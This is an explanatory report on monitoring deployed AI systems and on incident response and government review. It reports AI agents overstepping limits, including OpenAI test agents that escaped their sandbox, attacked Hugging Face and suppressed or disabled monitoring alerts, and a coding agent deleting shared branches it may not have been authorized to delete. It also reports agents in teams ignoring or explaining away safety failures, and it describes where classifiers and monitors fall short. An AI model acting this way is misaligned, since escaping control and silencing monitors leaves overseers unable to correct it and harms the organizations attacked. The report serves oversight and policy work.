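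A false-positive rate as low as 0.1% is difficult to establish before launch. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, it detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. But by the rule of three, even 300 harmless prompts without a false flag would show only that the rate is probably below 1%, which allows up to 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

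Sensitivity is even harder to check in use. The hospital can find missed cases by reviewing a sample of patients without alerts, but here the one missed conversation is among about 999,000 that the classifier did not flag. Someone who read 1,000 of those every day would find a missed case about once in three years. A more practical check is to send known test prompts through the live service and count how many the classifier catches. Anthropic got a check of this kind when its nuclear classifier flagged deliberately alarming prompts from some of its own testers, who did not know it was running. However, test prompts only show how well the classifier detects harms that testers think of.

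### What a second filter saves and loses

A company can reduce false flags by having a slower, more careful model recheck them. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier, rather than the user, approves riskier actions. A quick first filter errs on the side of blocking, and a second filter reasons through only the actions that the first one flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both stages.

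The second filter reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true share could be between about 9% and 30%.

In other words, the second filter kept about 5% of the false flags and 89% of the correct ones. If it did equally well on the million conversations, which is far from certain, the daily figures would be:

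| | One filter | Two filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,000 | 47 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 15% |
| Review time | 84 hours | 4.6 hours |

The second filter saves 79 hours of review a day but misses one more harmful conversation a day, or 365 a year. That trade is worth making for spam but not for help with a weapon. A company could also use some of the saved time to loosen the first filter so that it flags more conversations. If this raised the first filter's sensitivity to 97% and its false-positive rate to 1%, the two filters together would send reviewers 8.6 harmful conversations and about 470 harmless ones a day, which would take 40 hours to review.

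Reviewers should also read some of the flags that the second filter discards. If they read 50 a day, they would find a real case about every 19 days, so they would need months to notice that the filter was discarding more real cases than expected.

The response to a flag matters as much as the error rates. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block at a false-positive rate of 0.4% (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Anthropic therefore has the agent look for a safer way to continue after a block instead of ending the session, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The same false-positive rate would be too high if each flag closed a customer's account.

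### Human reviewers miss things too

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each risky action, and they approved 97% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read such requests. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

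Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused six that it had allowed, so combining both judgments would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. An engineer reviewing a command that would delete her company's database is probably more careful. But the decline over a session is the same alert fatigue that occurs in hospitals, and it is a problem for anyone reviewing 1,009 flags. A reviewer who checks 96 flags a day would see less than one real case a day. Managers can slip known harmful examples into the queue, which gives reviewers something to find and shows how many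 they miss.

Human review is more useful for common faults. If the insurer's claims handlers graded a random 400 conversations a month, they could measure a 5% rate of wrong answers to within about two percentage points. The handlers need written criteria, and two of them should grade some of the same conversations, because the score means little if they often disagree. A random sample is nearly useless for rare harms, since 1,000 conversations from the service above would have only about a 1% chance of including a harmful one.

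### Summaries of use

Some problems show up only across many conversations, but reading them all would be impractical and a serious invasion of privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that uses AI to find patterns in conversations and report them in aggregate. The system groups conversations by topic and leaves out private details, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*.

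With a tool like this, the insurer might learn that hundreds of customers were asking its claims chatbot for medical advice, a use nobody had tested. It would probably miss 10 harmful conversations in a million, because they would be too few to form a topic. The insurer also couldn't work out whose account to suspend from a summary without identities.

In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described a method that gives up some privacy to fill this gap. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred *tokens* (word fragments), then condenses hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that cites particular interactions. If the report looks worrying, a reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random selection of others. The summaries have the same access restrictions as the original conversations.

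This method can reveal click farms as well as harms that nobody anticipated. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on its list. Anthropic also used it to recheck the nuclear classifier's flags, and it correctly classified the conversations about the Middle East as harmless.

Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. A report built from 200 summaries would still contain about eight that were not accurate enough, so reviewers need to check the original interactions before they ban anyone.

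### Logs of agents' actions

An agent's log should record every action with its time and result, the instruction that led to it, and any approval or block. Staff can then reconstruct what happened, including steps the agent left out of its report to the user.

Reviewers cannot determine from a log alone whether an action was authorized. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent began deleting shared copies, though the user may have meant only those on his own machine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An organization can make authorization easier to judge by listing the actions that always need explicit consent. For the insurer, these might include any payment above $5,000 and any change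 to a customer's bank details.

Counts taken from logs are usually too low. When AISI built an automated monitor to count models' attempts to cheat on its tests, it described the results as lower bounds because the monitor could miss some attempts.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

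### Reports from users

Users notice problems that no classifier is built to detect, such as a chatbot that politely gives them wrong information about their own policy. A button next to each reply and a way to reach a person let users report these problems at little cost. But users can't report an error they believe, and people who use a system to do harm won't report that it helped them. The victims of a scam may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. A fall in complaints is therefore weak evidence that the system has improved, particularly if the button has recently become harder to find.

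### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why and tested remedies.

In their main experiments, either one agent or a team of nine wrote a piece of software. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Anthropic models, typically about 30 times in each arrangement.

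One task was to build a sepsis classifier that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals. The researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard for the teams.

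With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sensitivity 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. It is therefore hard to predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or of a team on a different task.

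The main explanation the researchers found was *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they found fewer failures. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each coder kept to its own part, even though nobody was looking after the whole.

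On the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4, and was no longer statistically significant, once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it. This result is not conclusive, because another AI model labeled these behaviors from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome. On the recommender task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

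| Change to the team | Average gain in sensitivity on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 points |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification did not make agents test more, and Srinivasan and colleagues inferred that it made their decisions more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although it left one model 8 points short on the recommender. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

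The experiments used only Claude models, and both software tasks forced a choice between safety and a business goal, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other teams. The remedy is easy enough to try anyway. An insurer with separate agents for reading claims, checking policies and making payments could make one of them responsible for the whole claim, with the power to stop a payment, and then test the agents together on old claims.

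## Responding to failures: rollback, withdrawal and incident reports

Suppose the running total of missed sepsis cases reaches the hospital's alarm limit. Something has probably changed, but nobody knows what, and about 270 patients are in the hospital, assuming an average stay of five days. The hospital should have written down its response before launch, because few people make good decisions about an unfamiliar failure in the middle of the night.

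### The response, step by step

Staff first have to confirm that the alarm is real. The chart gives a false alarm about every two years, so if real faults are equally rare, about half of all alarms will be false. The data scientist checks that the recorded diagnoses are right and that laboratory results reached the software on time. She then runs the software on the fixed set of past admissions that the hospital keeps for testing updates. If the scores match the old ones, the software hasn't changed, and the cause is in its data, the patients or their treatment.

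The hospital should set a deadline for confirming an alarm, perhaps four hours, and treat the alarm as real if the deadline passes. Some failures require action sooner. If an insurer's claims agent seems to be paying claims twice, someone should stop the agent first and investigate afterward, because a few hours' delay is less harmful than duplicate payments the insurer may never recover.

The hospital can limit the harm before it understands the fault. It should tell ward staff at once that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis. Checking 270 patients at ten minutes each takes 45 hours, so nurses should check their own patients rather than leave this to the project team. Before a rollback, somebody should also copy the logs, settings and software version, because the rollback can overwrite this evidence. For the claims agent, limiting the harm means revoking its passwords and payment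 access. Rolling the agent back to an earlier version won't recover money already paid out.

Switching the alert off is not always the safer choice. The hospital sees about 19 sepsis cases a week. If staff act on every alert but find no other cases themselves, the options compare like this:

| Procedure | Cases caught in time | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Alert working as promised | 80% | 15.4 |
| Alert after a moderate fall | 70% | 13.5 |
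| Manual checks, skills intact | 65% | 12.5 |
| Alert after a severe fall | 55% | 10.6 |
| Manual checks, skills faded (assumed) | 50% | 9.6 |

If the alert's performance falls moderately, switching it off would mean one more late treatment a week, so the hospital would do better to keep it on and add manual checks while it investigates. If performance falls severely, switching the alert off would prevent about two late treatments a week, provided the nurses can still do the job unaided. If their skills have faded, switching it off would lead to more late treatments.

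Going back to an earlier version may be better than either, but only if the fault is in the new version. If the laboratory's results are arriving late, the old software will miss the same patients.

The hospital can use the chart again to find the cause. The last time the running total was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the problem began, so staff should look for anything that changed around then, such as a new laboratory machine. They should also ask why the daily checks didn't catch the problem.

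The hospital then has to tell the people affected. By the time the chart signals a fall to 70%, the alert will have missed about 32 cases, 11 more than if it were working properly. Nobody can tell which 11 the fault caused, so the hospital should review all 32 and talk to each patient or family whose treatment came late. It should also tell the vendor, because other hospitals may have the same fault.

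The chief medical officer, who originally accepted the risk, decides whether to bring the alert back. Good conditions for doing so are a known cause, a fix that works on the missed cases, and a new silent run if the software has changed. A few good weeks are not enough, since results can improve by chance. If nobody can find the cause, or the same fault returns after a repair, the hospital should withdraw the alert permanently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint lists removal from use among the possible outcomes.

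### Why a fallback needs rehearsal

A fallback can fail for technical reasons. The vendor may have deleted the old version, or that version may no longer read the current laboratory format. The person with authority to switch the alert off may not have the password. The hospital can check for these problems by restoring the old version on a test copy and having someone on a night shift turn the alert off while a colleague times it.

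Lost skill is harder to notice. If a fifth of the nurses leave each year, about half the staff after three years will never have worked without the alert and won't have learned the fallback procedure. An occasional shift without the alert gives them practice but is a poor measure of their skill, because the whole hospital sees fewer than one sepsis case per shift. A better test is to give nurses 20 old charts, some of them from patients with sepsis, and compare the results with those of nurses who took the same test before launch.

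Sometimes a company can't return to the manual procedure because it no longer has the staff. If an insurer's chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day and a claims handler can manage 40, the insurer needs 50 handlers on the day it switches the chatbot off. If it has kept ten, they can take 400 conversations, so the plan has to specify which customers come first. A customer whose house has flooded should be helped before one asking about a billing date.

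### Who has to report a failure

Telling patients or customers about failures is often voluntary or required only by contract. Reporting to the government is mandatory for some systems, but the definition of an incident varies widely between rules.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
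| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, in a law amended to align with California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No duty on the company to publish the report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, now postponed | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market authority | Not routine | Set by each country |
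| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | Not routine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles, as amended in 2025 | Crashes with a death, hospital treatment, a deployed airbag or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days; monthly for many lesser crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Published, with some details withheld | About $28,000 a day per violation, up to about $139 million |
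| FDA medical device reports | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Public database | Court orders, seizure and, in serious cases, fines |

The EU's duty for high-risk systems was due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later. The duty for general-purpose models already applies.

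If the FDA regulates the sepsis alert as a medical device, the hospital itself must report any death that the alert may have contributed to. It has ten working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. The FDA doesn't regulate every such product, so the hospital should find out before launch whether it regulates this one.

The FDA's rule is the broadest of these in one useful way, because manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would probably cause serious harm. The crash order requires reports only after a crash.

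SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that one incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Harm on that scale is one of the law's four kinds of incident. Two others require a death or an injury. The fourth doesn't require any harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

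The penalties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report but face no fine under the law for ignoring it.

The public will learn little from California's reports. CalMatters (2025) explained that they go to the Office of Emergency Services, and that legislators and the governor may see them with trade secrets removed. The office's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. It also notes that the law protects employees who work on these risks, but not outside testers, from retaliation if they report a danger.

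New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amendments gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The main difference from California that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out is the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The first report can be short, and a company can write it in three days without knowing the cause. IRMI lists its contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

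The voluntary US texts have no equivalent of this table. The Blueprint's safety principle called for regular public reports but set no deadline for reporting a failure. NIST's framework recommends that organizations tell affected communities about incidents and errors but lets the organizations choose when and how, so a hospital could follow both texts and still take a year to disclose a fault.

A federal guideline could still gain some legal force through California. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the document's standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal document and then failed to meet its standards would violate state law.

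### Waymo's cars on California freeways

On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread widely.

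California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that its cars hit nothing there. The federal crash order would therefore not have required a report on that incident.

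The DMV restricted both Waymo's service permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). This stops the company from continuing the same trips and calling them tests. The order ended the freeway driving that had gone wrong but still let the cars use city streets.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere, adding Phoenix, Miami and Austin to the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The wider pause made sense because the same software drives the cars in every city and could mishandle a closure in Phoenix as easily as one near San Francisco.

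Waymo has also issued several software recalls since 2024. Because Waymo runs its own fleet, it can restrict the cars until a fix is ready and then update the software, without waiting for owners to visit a dealer.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company's own published analyses cover well over 100 million driverless miles and show its cars in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference too large to put down to luck. That distance is still too short for a firm comparison of deaths, because US traffic deaths run at only a little over one per 100 million miles. An average over all driving can also hide a fault in one rare situation, such as a closed freeway lane at night, so the cars could be much safer than people overall and still not be safe enough for freeway construction zones.

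Waymo could stop its cars anywhere at any time. California's DMV could stop them in the state by changing a permit, without a court order. The federal highway safety agency can order a recall, but usually only after an investigation.

### OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test environment where OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already been communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and their activity caused an outage in early July. OpenAI repaired the weakness behind the outage, but the agents then escaped through a different one. Because repairing one weakness does little to stop agents that keep looking for others, the outage was a good reason to halt the tests until staff understood why the agents were behaving this way.

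OpenAI's staff noticed the strange behavior and investigated it. But they didn't learn that their agents had attacked Hugging Face until they contacted the company, which had already revoked the credentials involved (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had weaker monitoring on its riskiest experiments than on the products it sold.

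OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. It later published its own technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards, and planned to centralize its incident response. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent should have no access to the systems that hold its logs, alarms and off switch, because otherwise responders may never get to confirm the signal, which is the first step of any response.

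California's new reporting law, SB 53, didn't help because the state said the incident fell below the law's threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law after the governor vetoed his earlier bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

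Officials turned to their general powers instead:

- In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).
- In September, California's attorney general opened an investigation. A subpoena followed around the start of October, amid reports of a wider federal consumer-protection probe of AI developers, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
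- On November 16, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance.

California is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that the suit singles it out over something every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

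California is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and wants a judge to order changes, which would probably matter more.

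OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, just as it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It needed no permit to run them, so no agency could stop them by withdrawing one. SB 53 allows fines but not a shutdown, so the attorney general had to ask a judge for one. He filed suit 118 days after OpenAI announced the incident, whereas the DMV had Waymo's cars off California's freeways six days after they drove into the closure.

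## Government review of frontier models before release

US agencies test some *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, before their public release. No federal law requires developers to take part. The reviews take place under testing agreements with NIST that date from 2024 and a framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The government has kept the framework's text secret.

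### CAISI's testing agreements

NIST's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The center, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

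The 2024 agreements were to give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The 2026 agreements also cover both periods and include joint research on the models' capabilities and security. Developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

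Versions without safeguards let testers measure what a model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak. Testing only the public version would show how well the safeguards work, but if the model refused to write an attack program, testers would learn only that the safeguard worked on that request.

US officials said they were looking for threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News. If CAISI finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer, but the developer decides what to do. NIST isn't a regulator and can't stop a release. In 2024, it planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. A company would probably take a warning about a serious risk seriously, because it would have trouble explaining later why it had ignored one.

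The public might never hear of the warning, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The government may now be even less open. The page announcing the May agreements later disappeared from its website, and officials gave Reuters no immediate explanation. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, an insurer choosing between two models for its chatbot can't use the government's test results.

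### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The government had considered a 90-day review period, which the final order cut to 30 days, Mondaq reports. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

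Trump signed the final version on June 2. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a review that works like this for a developer:

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies maintain a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*.
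2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing passes that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.
3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protect the model during this time.
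4. **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access. One aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.
5. **Release.** The developer releases the model. The order does not require anyone's approval.

The threshold in the first step is unusual because it measures a model's capability. California's SB 53 sets its threshold by the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can work out from its own records. The law firm Jenner & Block suggests in *New AI Executive Order* that the federal government may be moving away from computing thresholds. Measuring capability makes sense because a small model can be better at hacking than a large one. But a developer can't run a secret test on its own model, so it has to ask the government and should do so early. If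 an answer takes three weeks and the developer asks only when the model is ready, the release could slip by seven weeks instead of four.

The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious risk during the 30-day period. It gives no agency the power to demand changes, extend the period or refuse a release.

The order also says that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but section 5 leaves their powers under other laws intact, so the clause doesn't rule out the government blocking a model. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

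### When the 30 days end

People often describe the 30 days as running up to public release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), for example, described government access "up to 30 days before release". The period in the order ends earlier, when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum time between that point and public release. Suppose two developers each give the government a new model on March 1 and allow the full 30 days:

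| | Developer in a hurry | Developer that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | March 1 | March 1 |
| Trusted partners get access | March 31 | March 31 |
| Public release | April 1 | May 15 |
| Partners' head start on the public | 1 day | 45 days |
| Government's head start on the public | 31 days | 75 days |

Both developers have followed the order, but only the second has given a power company time to find and repair flaws in its systems before attackers can use the same model. The order also sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could offer the government five days and still comply.

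A longer period would help the testers somewhat. Suppose each attempt to break into a simulated company network takes an AI agent two days, and the agencies can run 200 copies at once. In 30 days they can make 3,000 attempts. If none succeeds, the true success rate is probably less than 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, provided that the attempts are independent and realistic. Criminals who made 10,000 attempts might still succeed up to ten times. With 90 days, the agencies could make 9,000 attempts, and if all of them failed, that figure would fall to about three.

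They could do the same in 30 days by running 600 copies, so more computers can make up for some of the lost time. The testers' own work is harder to speed up, because they have to learn how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, and a model may pass a test in the sixth week that it failed in the first.

### The June 2026 interventions

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The department cited national security, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was based on export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. Fortune (2026) reported that it even covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens.

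Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's reviews. Protect Democracy also stated that the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

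The government first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without publishing their names or how it chose them. It lifted all the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

Both models were already in use, so this was not a pre-release review. It also was not a penalty for declining the new framework, which did not exist yet. By then, Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the government for almost two years, so voluntary testing evidently does not protect a developer from a compulsory order.

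It doesn't protect the developer's customers either. An insurer whose claims agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent on a Friday night and waited at least 18 days to get it back. The insurer could have kept working if it had already tested a second model or still had enough claims handlers. Developers can also prepare by keeping verified records of their business customers, which might let them cut off only the accounts an order covers, although an order that includes individual foreign employees would still be hard to apply.

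Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The allegation probably concerns GPT-5.6. It is made "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove from direct knowledge. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request about two weeks after the order to Anthropic and before the voluntary framework was finished.

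The three ways in which the government has become involved differ a good deal:

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the order | Export-control directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer decline? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What brings a model in | An agreement with its developer | Cyber capabilities above a secret threshold | A decision by the Commerce Department |
| What the government gets | Access before and after release | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | Suspension of access for foreign nationals |
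| Power to stop a release | None | None in the order | Yes, in effect |

### A finished framework that remains secret

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went over it with companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia are among the companies that know the details, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

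Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In a letter of October 30, the government said that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would withhold every one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list that came with the letter:

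- a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft executive order dated May 24, which the government cited as its record on the legal authority for the framework
- 28 emails and letters, dated June 25 to September 17, that told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified records. In August, however, a White House official defended the secrecy by telling reporters that being unclassified did not mean a document would be broadcast to everyone. The government may have classified the framework later, or classified only parts of it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions as of November 6, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

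The list shows that the government was already clearing trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework, and that it sent these messages every three days on average. The process is therefore in regular use, although the list doesn't show how many models it has covered. The government also said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which ones to clear, so a developer that plans to take part should expect to hand over such a list.

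### A useful early look, or licensing in all but name?

Supporters see the review as a precaution that places little burden on developers. BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point", even for people who dislike the 30-day period. The Congressional Research Service thought the review might reveal earlier where a model is vulnerable and how it could be abused. The NSA also knows of attack methods that a private company may never have seen. A developer faces a delay of about a month and some awkward questions about its training data and test results, but it still makes the final decision.

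Critics mainly object that this final decision may exist only on paper. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Protect Democracy called it a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Mondaq's analysis was milder, but it also suggested that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

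The argument is that the government has shown it can cut off customers' access to a leading model within hours, so a developer that ignores the voluntary review can't be sure the same won't happen to its own model. On this view, the developer will therefore submit its model and accept the partners that officials prefer, and since the criteria are secret, it has little basis for objecting if officials treat it worse than a competitor.

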